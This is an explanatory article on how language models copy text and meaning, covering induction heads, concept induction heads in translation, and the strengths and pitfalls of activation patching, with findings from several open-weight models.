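# How language models copy meaning across languages and code styles

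## What is the difference between copying text and copying meaning?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. To generate text, a program picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Much of the output repeats something earlier in the text, such as a character's name, a variable in a program or a clause from a contract. Often the repetition is exact, but a model can also express the meaning of earlier text in another form, as it does when it translates a passage or rewrites a program in a different style. Since 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, have worked out fairly well how models copy text exactly. They know less about how models copy meaning, and most of what they know comes from studying single words and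 short programs in open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper sold his boat in March". If the model later writes the same sentence, it has copied the text, which preserves the words, their order and spelling, and the meaning. If it writes "Le gardien du phare a vendu son bateau en mars", it has copied only the meaning. The keeper, the boat, the sale and the month are all still there, but the English words are gone. The French also uses two words, "a vendu", for "sold" and puts the keeper before the lighthouse.

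Programs allow the same thing. Suppose the prompt contains this piece of Python:

```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total += price
```

and the model writes:

```python
total = sum(prices)
```

Both versions leave the same number in `total`, but the second replaces three lines, including the loop, with one line that calls `sum()`. This preserves most of the original's behaviour, though not all of it, because the loop also leaves behind a variable `price` that holds the last item. Two programs behave the same in a particular respect, which here is the value of `total`.

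The surface form of text or code is the particular tokens, language or coding style used to express its content. Verbatim copying repeats earlier text token by token, so it keeps the surface form. Copying by meaning reproduces what earlier text means or what earlier code does, and may use a different surface form. A single mechanism does not handle both, for a reason related to the units in which a model works.

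### Tokens

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that no list of whole words can be complete, because new words appear all the time. Most leading models instead use a method called byte-pair encoding. *VocabTailor* (2025) explains that this method starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, typically 50 to 200 thousand tokens. The most common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words stay split into several.

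Language models read text in pieces called tokens, which are chosen by how often they appear rather than by what they mean. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, receives as *window*, *p* and *ane*. The last two pieces mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to combine all three to work out that the text is about a sheet of glass. Another example is the bird "waxwing", which is split into *w*, *ax* and *wing*, where the last two pieces are words with the wrong meaning.

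The same word can be split into different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it, because tokenisers usually attach that space to the word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is a single token with a space in front but becomes *R* and *alph* without one, as at the start of a paragraph. A repetition that looks exact on the page may therefore not be exact in tokens.

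### The residual stream and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The layers do not replace a vector. They add to it. After any number of layers, the vector at a given position is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written there:

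```text
h(after layer n) = h(start) + sum over layers 1 to n of (attention output + MLP output)
```

This running sum is called the residual stream. What one layer adds to it stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it. This picture comes from Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still bases its account of the transformer on it.

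Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. Anything a model copies from earlier text has to pass through them, which is why research on copying focuses largely on these heads.

A head performs two operations. It settles where to look, and it moves something from there. For the looking, the head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key from each position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. For the moving, the head computes a value at each position, averages the values according to the weights, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. With *t* for the current position and *s* for the positions it can read:

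```text
weight(t, s) = softmax over s of ( query(t) · key(s) / √d )
output(t)    = O × sum over s of ( weight(t, s) × value(s) )
```

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax turns raw match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the matrix *O* converts the result into the format of the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head attends is separable from what information it moves. One could run a model once, record each head's attention pattern, and run the model again with those patterns frozen, and the heads would move information exactly as before. A head can therefore use one property of the text to locate a position and copy a different property from it.

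### How a model repeats text token by token

Verbatim copying depends on this separation. Suppose the bird's name appears in a text as the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing*, and later begins again with *w*. The next token should be *ax*.

The preparation happens in an early layer, where a head attends from every position to the one before it and copies the previous token into the residual stream at the current position. The vector at *ax* then encodes both the current token, *ax*, and the previous one, *w*. The vector at *wing* likewise encodes that *ax* came before it.

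At the second *w*, a head in a later layer forms its query from the current token and its keys from each position's record of the previous token. The best match is the position just after the first *w*, where the recorded token is *w*. The head attends to that position, whose values carry its own token, *ax*. The head writes this information into the residual stream at the second *w*, which raises the model's score for *ax* as the next token. Once *ax* is in the text, a new search from *ax* finds *wing* and raises its score, so the model copies the word one token at a time.

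The later head is a token induction head. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small transformers with two layers and no MLPs, but not in one-layer models, as expected, since the later head needs the earlier one's output. They also tested the heads on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The heads still located the matching position in the earlier copy, although the text had no meaning and no ordinary statistics. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this test. On repeated random tokens, whichever tokens they are, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's score.

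The effect also appears in more recent models, though unevenly. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models of seven to nine billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability each model gave to the word that had followed it. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma favoured that word over the others, but Llama hardly did. Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores weakened the preference, whereas disabling random heads mostly strengthened it. In Mistral, the correct word had a probability of 4.3% with one high-scoring head disabled and 1.4% with 100 disabled. The probabilities are low, probably because one repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list will repeat. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism is more complicated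 in large models than in two-layer ones because many components take part, but the principle is the same.

### Why this fails for translation

Feucht and colleagues give the example of the French *pommes de terre*, which is four tokens starting with *p* and *ommes*, and its English counterpart "potatoes", which is two, *pot* and *atoes*. Suppose the French is in the prompt and the model has just written *pot*. The induction head would copy whatever followed an earlier *pot*, but there isn't one. Even if it attended to the French phrase, it would promote a French token instead of *atoes*. Matching the tokens one by one wouldn't work either, because the two phrases have different numbers of tokens and no French token corresponds to *atoes*.

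A rule for copying literal text can't explain how models copy meaning, but a head that follows that rule may still help to do so. In a 40-layer Anthropic model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 that passed their test on random tokens and also helped to translate. They showed the model the same sentence about a temple in English, French and German. As the model processed the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, moving out of sequence where the word order differed. On random tokens, the head scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for promoting the token there, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. It also did not always promote the correct word directly in the translations, and the researchers guessed that later layers complete the process.

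They suggested that earlier layers may already have given the English and French words for the same thing similar vectors, so a head that matches similar vectors, and not only identical tokens, could match words across the two languages. This is only one head, in examples they called anecdotal, but it shows that a translating head would need to match on and carry over information that isn't tied to particular tokens. Feucht and colleagues argue that models have largely separate heads for this, called concept induction heads, which attend to the end of an earlier word and carry over the word as a whole.

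### A test for copying by meaning

An output is a clear case of copying meaning only if it preserves the original's meaning or behaviour, shares few tokens with it, and depends on the original being in the context.

Keeping the meaning is the easiest part to check, at least for short material. One can compare a translated word with a list of accepted translations, or run both versions of a program on the same inputs and compare the results.

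The condition about tokens is there to provide evidence, because a model may copy by meaning and still produce the same words. Feucht and colleagues compare this to copying a sentence by hand. Someone who knows how to write "windowpane" doesn't need to copy it letter by letter, but the result looks the same either way. An exact copy therefore doesn't show how it was produced. If the tokens differ, the token induction circuit can't be the whole explanation.

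Copying depends on the original text, which separates it from recalling a fact from training, though the two can look the same. When a model translates "La capitale de l'Australie est Canberra" into English, it may produce "Canberra" because the word is in the French sentence, or because the fact appeared many thousands of times in its training data. Changing the sentence to "La capitale de l'Australie est Perth" distinguishes the two explanations, since a faithful translation now has to end in "Perth".

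A plausible guess can also look like copied meaning, and it can be harder to catch. Given a list called `prices` and a variable called `total`, many programmers would write `sum(prices)`, and a model might do so from the names alone. One way to check is to change the loop so that it adds only prices above ten. A model that has copied the behaviour will leave out the lower prices too, while one that has guessed will probably still write `sum(prices)`. Bajaj and colleagues faced the same problem with single words, because a model shown "blue" is apt to predict "sky" whether or not "sky" came next in the list. They shuffled their list 5,000 times and averaged the results, so that such associations cancelled out and only the effect of position remained.

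Training still plays a part in copying meaning. A model that turns "keeper" into "gardien" learnt French during training, but the content it expresses has to come from the context. Activation patching applies the same reasoning inside the network by putting a piece of the model's internal state from one prompt into the processing of another.

### Two routes in reading

The idea that a model might have two parallel ways of copying comes from the psychology of reading. According to the dual-route theory, a person can read a word aloud by turning its letters into sounds one after another, or by recognising the whole word and retrieving its meaning and pronunciation together. *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading* explains that an invented word such as "sploice" has no stored entry to retrieve, so the reader has to sound it out. "Yacht" has to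 be recognised as a whole word, because sounding it out by the rules gives the wrong pronunciation.

Some of the most striking evidence for the theory came from people with brain injuries. In 1966 the psychologists Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". He evidently understood roughly what the words meant but could no longer access their letters. The condition is now known as deep dyslexia.

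Feucht and colleagues apply the scheme to language models, with tokens in place of letters. Token induction corresponds to the spelling route and can copy anything, including nonsense. Copying by whole words corresponds to the other route and only works for words the model knows. If the comparison holds, a model that has lost its token route should make mistakes like that patient's, getting the meaning right but the wording wrong.

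This is an analogy, not evidence about transformers. Reading aloud turns print into sound, while a language model takes in tokens and produces tokens, many of which are whole words. Psychologists also disagree about whether the dual-route theory is right for human readers. *The reading brain*, a review of the field, also describes a rival, the triangle model, which links spelling, sound and meaning differently. *NDRA* presents a model of reading aloud that uses a single route, though so far it covers only one-syllable words and readers without brain damage.

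## How does activation patching show what a model has copied?

Changing Canberra to Perth in a prompt shows whether a model's output depends on the earlier text, but not which part of the network carried the city's name forward. Activation patching can help find that part by replacing a single internal vector. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same, so any change in the output must come from that replacement.

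### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. Choose two prompts on which the model behaves differently.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and record its activations.
3. Run it on the target prompt, and at a chosen layer and position overwrite the activation with the recorded one.
4. Let the run finish, so that all later components work from the altered state.
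5. Compare the output probabilities with those of the unpatched target run.

A full experiment repeats this for many layers and positions. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the overwriting step as

```text
h_i^(j)(target) := h_i'^(j)(source)
```

where *h* is the residual stream, *j* is the layer, and *i* and *i'* are positions in the target and source prompts. The positions can differ because the prompts may have different lengths.

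Dumas and colleagues used patching to study word translation, with pairs of concepts such as BOOK and LEMON. A simplified version of their design, with invented numbers, shows how to read the results. The target prompt asks for the English for "citron", and the source prompt asks for the Italian for "Buch":

```text
target:  Français: "citron" - English: "
source:  Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "
```

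In practice, a few completed translations come before each line to show the model what to do. The researcher takes the state at the last token of the source prompt, puts it at the last token of the target prompt, and looks at four possible answers. The rows below the first show five possible outcomes of the patched run.

| Run (all numbers invented) | lemon | limone | book | libro | What the patched state supplied |
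|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| "lemon" stays on top | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Nothing that changed the answer |
| "limone" wins | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | The choice of Italian, but not BOOK |
| "book" wins | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.04 | BOOK, but not the choice of Italian |
| "libro" wins | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.75 | Both BOOK and Italian |
| No answer wins | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Probably just damage |

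"Book" would be the best evidence of copying by meaning. The concept BOOK occurs only in the source prompt, as "Buch", and nothing in that prompt calls for English, so the model can't have produced the word by repeating tokens. "Libro" is much weaker evidence because it will always appear if the researcher patches late enough, since the final layer's vector at the last position completely determines the next token.

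An unchanged "lemon" is harder to interpret. The patched state might still have held BOOK, because heads in later layers can read "citron" from earlier in the target prompt and add LEMON back. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, instead takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else.

These probabilities are for the first token of each answer. If a tokeniser started both "limone" and "libro" with *li*, the experiment couldn't tell them apart, so Dumas and colleagues made sure no two of their answers shared a first token. They also accepted synonyms, so "magasin" and "boutique" were both correct for SHOP in French.

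To measure the size of an effect, researchers often calculate how far the patch moved the output towards that of a reference run. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice questions, uses a formula of this kind:

```text
recovery = (patched − unpatched) / (reference − unpatched)
```

Researchers often compare logit differences. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before the softmax, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the "book" row, the difference between "book" and "lemon" is ln(0.65/0.08), or about 2.1, and without the patch it is −4.4. A suitable reference is a run that translates the French "livre" into English. If that run gives "book" a probability of 0.80 and "lemon" 0.01, its difference is 4.4, and the patch has moved the difference 74% of the way from −4.4 to 4.4.

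Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than probabilities, because components add to logits directly. Adding two to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But logit differences can mislead too. In the bottom row of the table, "book" is no more likely than it was without the patch, yet the formula gives a recovery of 32% because the score for "lemon" has fallen sharply. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately.

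### Choosing what to overwrite

Researchers usually start by patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position. This shows when information arrives there, but not which attention head moved it.

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of patch to study what models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code. The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first, the description matched the code. In the second, they changed the description, for example from "even" to "odd". In the third, they changed the code, for example from 0 to 1. All three versions had the same number of tokens, so their positions lined up. In the four open-weight models tested, patching was effective at the changed text in early layers, at a few later tokens in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt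 in late layers. This is what one would expect if information moves from the changed text towards the answer, but it doesn't identify the heads that move it.

Later layers can partly undo a patch at a single layer, since what they add to the vector depends on the target prompt. To prevent this, a researcher can overwrite the same position at layer *j* and at every layer after it. If the position is the last token of "citron", any head that attends to it from layer *j* onward gets only information from the source run's "Buch" position. Dumas and colleagues used this version because the concept seemed to reach the end of the prompt through several layers. Raising *j* step by step also shows when later positions stop drawing information from the word, because after that the patch has no effect. The patch still copies everything from the source position, including any trace of German.

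Patching the outputs of selected attention heads is more precise. It changes only those outputs, so it can show that a particular head carries BOOK. Feucht and colleagues score heads for copying in this way. The patch alone doesn't show whether the difference came from where the head attended or from what it read there, or whether the head affected the answer directly or through a later head. Path patching can separate the direct and indirect routes by sending the altered output to only one chosen component while all the others receive the original.

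Researchers can also replace stored keys and values. Language models usually keep the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text to avoid recomputing them, and later positions have no other access to the earlier text. Replacing them tests what information from that text later positions can use. Replacing only the values in a layer changes the content its attention heads read from the same positions, while replacing the keys changes where the heads attend. Some experiments on programs hide the code itself and leave the model only the keys and values of the tokens after it. A stored value may still combine information about a program's behavior, names and coding style, and replacing the whole value can't separate them.

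### Sufficient, necessary or only present

Putting BOOK into a run about lemons tests whether a state is sufficient to produce the answer. To test whether a state is necessary, a researcher can start with a prompt that the model translates correctly and replace the state with one from another prompt. If the translation fails, the state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, and stress that a component can pass one and fail the other.

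Suppose two heads both carry BOOK to the end of the prompt, and either is enough. Patching in one head's output produces "book", but removing one head changes nothing because the other still works. Now suppose the model writes "book" only when one head supplies the concept and another supplies the choice of English. Removing either head breaks the translation, but patching only one into a run that lacks both doesn't produce "book". A researcher who ran only one kind of test would miss the heads in one of these cases.

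Ablation tests whether a model needs a particular head, and it doesn't require a second prompt. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros or, in mean ablation, with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning in a network. Both methods remove everything the head contributed to this particular prompt. If the translation then fails, the head may have carried the concept BOOK or the information that the text is a translation exercise. Patching from a prompt that differs only in the concept avoids this ambiguity.

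There is also a stricter sense of "sufficient". When a patch turns "lemon" into "book", the rest of the target run still does its normal work, such as choosing English. Barez and colleagues define a score that removes this help by replacing everything except the chosen components. With *M* for average performance, their two scores are

```text
necessity   = 1 − M(chosen components replaced) / M(intact model)
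sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(intact model)
```

They report that a circuit, a set of connected components that produces a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. A circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

Steering adds a vector to a state without replacing it. A researcher averages the states from many prompts about books, subtracts the average from prompts about lemons, and adds the difference to a new run, scaled by a factor α:

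```text
h := h + α × (mean for BOOK − mean for LEMON)
```

If the model then writes "book", adding the vector was enough to change the answer. This doesn't show that the model normally uses that vector to produce "book".

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) suggests why subtraction might isolate a concept. It proposes that a state is approximately a sum of terms, each binding a piece of content to a role, such as "actor" to the subject of a sentence. If two states differ only in their subject, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared terms. For sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", this formula captured more than 60% of the variance in the states of three language models. That is a fairly good fit, but the sentences were very simple and had a fixed structure.

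The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer and shows which tokens would be most likely from that state. If "book" ranks high midway through a translation into Italian, the state probably contains the concept in some form. But later layers might not use it, and only an intervention can show whether they do.

### Pitfalls and remedies

Patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds states that represent the landmark, and patching from an Italian version finds states that represent the language. Neither finds components that respond the same way to both prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* says that the contrast prompt essentially defines the task. For instance, if both translation prompts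 ask for English, patching can't show where the model represents the output language. Researchers can address this by trying several narrow contrasts to find out what each component tracks, then testing the resulting explanation on a wide range of prompts.

Ablation can make a head look less important than it is, because other heads compensate. The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, which can finish "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its heads copy the remaining name to the output, and when researchers ablate them, backup heads do part of the copying instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which compensation restored about 70% of a lost effect.

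*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested Pythia-1B, a small open-weight model, on a million tokens of ordinary text. Other components partly compensated for many of its later heads when those heads were ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of this compensation in GPT-2 small to two heads that normally reduce the score of copied names, rather than to spare copying heads. These two heads presumably have less to suppress once the copying heads are gone. Researchers can account for compensation by ablating whole groups of heads, or by measuring what a head itself adds to the output before they remove it. Sufficiency tests also help, since they can detect a head that has a backup.

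Effects measured one at a time may not add up, either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect of one component partly depends on the state of the others, and that this part grows with the distance between the original and patched activations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure it for two heads by comparing four runs:

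```text
T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)
```

*Y* is the output score, *u* and *v* are replacement outputs for the two heads, and 0 means a head keeps its original output. *T* is zero if replacing one head's output has the same effect whether or not the other's is replaced. In the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task, *T* was typically 2.62% of the later head's usual effect, although the largest value within a typical run was 17.4%. Kadu and colleagues fixed the later head's output throughout, so they didn't test whether the earlier head changes that output. The same four runs could show whether two heads that seem to copy a word do so independently.

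More worryingly, the patch may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the top point gives a new point *r*√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle. The paper also reports similar shifts in real models under three common types of intervention. Replacing a whole vector with one from a real run avoids mixing coordinates, but the states around it still come from a different prompt.

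Such a shift is often harmless, since later layers may ignore it. It becomes a problem when it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway happens to give the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested ways to detect this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Without an intervention, the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them.

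On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying the misleading interventions in every model. A better test was to keep later neurons within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer and check whether the effect survived. This caught most of the planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

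In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In one experiment on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the answer. The danger therefore seems greatest when researchers search for an intervention that works rather than copy a state from another run.

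Even a sound experiment may find only one of several circuits for the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could do the Mary and John task alone, and penalised later searches for reusing connections. They found two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each reached 100% accuracy. The two sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. They also found a set of just three connections, and could exclude any one of them and still find another good set. Chen and colleagues conclude that such alternatives coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage.

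That conclusion seems too strong. To test a set, they switched off the other 96% or so of the connections, so the model wasn't running normally. When they removed either of the two large sets from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though the other set was almost intact. So a set that works alone may not work alongside the rest of the model.

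*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that earlier studies can't reliably distinguish real differences between circuits from artefacts of the search. Most of these studies keep all of a chosen component's outgoing connections, including those the search didn't select. The paper's remedy is to extract circuits several times, test each one under other conditions, and confirm the results with interventions.

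No single patch can show that a component is the only cause of a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends combining several tests. For a head that seems to copy BOOK, patching in its output should produce the word, and ablating the head should make the word less likely. Both effects should also appear with new words and prompts, and patching unrelated heads should produce neither.

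## Which attention heads copy whole words?

To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time in four open-weight models: Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b from Meta, OLMo-2-7b from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia-6.9b from EleutherAI. Their test builds on earlier work about how models reassemble words that were split into several tokens. A head can copy "waxwing" as a unit only if some position in the text already holds the whole word, and that position is usually the word's last token.

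### How a split word comes together

A model reads from left to right, so each position can use only the text up to that point. The token "Space" could be the start of the Space Needle, a space station or the film *Space Jam*, and the model usually can't determine which is meant until it reaches the end of the name.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the token at one position, or one nearby, from the residual stream at that position. In Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last tokens of names and of words split into several tokens, but not elsewhere. For example, Llama-2-7b receives "northeastern" as *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. At the last token of such words, the probes soon failed to identify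 the earlier tokens, or even the current one. The researchers call this erasure, and suspect that the model overwrites the tokens as it builds a representation of the whole word.

Erasure is weak evidence by itself, because a failed probe shows that a token has become hard to read but not what has replaced it. The researchers also tried using erasure to find words and names in 500 Wikipedia articles. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they found were split words or names, but they found fewer than 2% of all the split words. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names, though some of the others were phrases such as "gold medalists".

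In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the last token holds the word. They ran Llama-2-7b on ordinary text, took the state at the last token of a word that had been split into several, and put it in place of the X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The new prompt contained none of the word's tokens, but the model still wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases when the state came from layers 5 to 7. For 77.4% of the words, the state from at least one layer worked.

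The test never worked for the remaining 22.6% of words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no entry for these words in its inner vocabulary, in which case it would presumably have to copy them token by token. But the test also replaces a token's starting vector with a state from a later layer, and some of the failures may come from that mismatch.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the process in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last token attends strongly to the word's earlier tokens, and after that it mostly ignores them. The MLPs then supply the word. To test the second step, the researchers split words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing*, and removed the few MLP outputs that the logit lens read as the full word. This reduced the share of words they could read from the residual stream from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made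 almost no difference.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely. They artificially split words that normally have their own token and checked whether the state near the end of the network resembled the state for the unsplit word. It did for *po* + *or* ("poor") but not for *err* + *or* ("error"). Both pairs end in *or*, so the difference must come from the first token. They then patched the attention output at the second token from successful runs into failed ones. Doing this in layer 1, the second of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers, moved the state 53% of the way towards the successful word.

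Busigin and Pinter also compared pairs with the same first token, such as *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*. For these pairs, the same attention patch had almost no effect (1%), while patching the MLP output in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore seems to bring in a signal from the earlier token, which the MLP then combines with the last token. They found attention and the MLP in these roles in all twelve models they tested. In Llama-2-7b, the pieces of even six-token words were mostly combined by layer 6.

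Busigin and Pinter doubt Kaplan and colleagues' proposal that the MLP looks words up in a stored list. When they scaled the MLP's output up from zero, the result improved smoothly, with no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared. But a vector from a lookup would also have a gradual effect if scaled this way, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. It also used only artificially split words, whereas Kaplan and colleagues included words that the tokeniser really splits. On either account, the whole word is usually available at its last token well before the middle of the network, and later heads can copy it from there.

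### The two copying scores

A head that copies the whole word "waxwing" should carry information about all its tokens, *w*, *ax* and *wing*, while a token induction head only needs to carry the next one. Feucht and colleagues therefore check whether a head's output makes the token after the next one more likely.

Their prompts contain a string of random tokens, then a word, then a line break, then the same random tokens and the first token of the word. The target prompt is the same except that other random tokens replace everything before the line break. A short version with made-up tokens looks like this:

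```text
source:  river | of | bolt | w | ax | wing
         river | of | bolt | w

target:  green | sum | at | lid | poke | ten
         river | of | bolt | w
```

In the source run, the model can predict *ax* at the end by copying "waxwing" from the first line, but in the target run it has nothing to copy. The researchers record one head's output at the second "bolt" in the source run, insert it at the same position in the target run, and measure how likely *ax* becomes after the final *w*.

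If the head is a token induction head, it writes *w* at the second "bolt" in the source run. This doesn't help in the target run, because *w* is already in the prompt and the model has to predict the token after it. If the head instead attends to *wing*, the end of the word, and writes the concept WAXWING, heads in later layers can read this concept from "bolt" when they process the final *w*, which makes *ax* more likely.

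If the patch raises the probability of *ax* from 0.0020 to 0.0031, to take invented numbers, the head scores 0.0011 on this word. Its concept copying score is the average over many words and names. With *c₂* for the second token of each one:

```text
concept copying score = average of [ P(c₂ with patch) − P(c₂ without patch) ]
```

The researchers also measured the effect on the first token but didn't use it to find concept heads, because both kinds of head should promote *w*.

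The token copying score uses the same procedure with a string of random tokens in place of the word. This time the researchers measure the first token of the string, *r₁*, at the position where they patch:

```text
token copying score = average of [ P(r₁ with patch) − P(r₁ without patch) ]
```

Random strings have no meaning as a whole, so a head can only score well here by copying a literal token.

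### The heads that score highest

For the concept copying score, Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". The subjects are mostly names. The researchers could have used ordinary split words like "waxwing" instead, but they argue that the choice matters little because the earlier experiments found the same erasure in both.

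In all four models, the heads with the highest concept copying scores were mostly different from those with the highest token copying scores. The two groups overlapped more in OLMo-2 and Pythia than in the Llama models. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in Llama-2, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and uncorrelated in Llama-3.

The 16 highest-scoring concept heads tended to be in the early-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. But part of this difference comes from how the scores are defined. A head can raise the probability of *ax* only if a later layer carries its output from "bolt" to the next position. A head in the final layer has no later layer, so its concept copying score must be zero. The token copying score has no such restriction, because the researchers measure it at the position where they patch. So we can't rule out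 from these scores that late heads also carry whole words.

In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 (layer 14, head 1) has the highest concept copying score, 0.0011, which is about ten times that of the next head. Even so, patching it raises the probability of the second token by only about a tenth of a percentage point on average.

Small effects are expected because the patch changes only one head out of 1,024, everything else in the target run comes from a prompt with nothing to copy, and the information still has to reach the next position. But they make the ranking fragile. Below head 14.1, a head's rank depends on tiny differences in probability, and later experiments treat the top 80 as a group. Removing heads in this order gives better evidence for the ranking, since it has large effects on translation and much smaller ones on literal copying.

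### Where the heads attend

If these heads really copy whole words, they should attend to the place where the whole word is. Feucht and colleagues tested this with prompts that contain a name only in the first half. They measured how much attention each head pays from the last repeated random token to the last token of the name. In the "waxwing" example, this is the attention from the second "bolt" to *wing*. For comparison, they put random tokens in place of the name and measured the attention to the first of these. With *A* for attention, *xₙ′* for the last repeated random token and *cₘ* for the last token of the name, the two scores are:

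```text
last-token matching = average of A(xₙ′ → cₘ)
next-token matching = average of A(xₙ′ → r₁)
```

The scores weight the attention to each position by the size of its value vector. Heads often direct much of their attention to the start of the prompt when their function isn't needed, and the value vectors there tend to be small. Without the weighting, this attention would distort the scores.

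Token heads and concept heads mostly behaved as predicted. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", its top token heads attend to *window* and its top concept heads attend to *ane*. In the same model, token copying scores correlated with next-token matching (r = 0.63), and concept copying scores with last-token matching (r = 0.44). The correlations were significant in all four models.

The second correlation is only moderate. Squaring it shows that attention to the last token accounts for about 19% of the variation in concept copying, compared with 40% for the token scores. The correlation may also depend heavily on head 14.1, since one extreme value can change a correlation a lot. But a head that copies whole words wouldn't necessarily put all its attention on the last token. The model may already have guessed "windowpane" after reading *window* and *p*, and Feucht and colleagues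 found some heads that spread their attention over the word.

Some heads copy both single tokens and whole words. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of words, including *ane* in "windowpane". Head 13.23 is a concept head that also pays some attention to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. The labels "token head" and "concept head" refer to a head's place in two rankings, and a head can be high in both.

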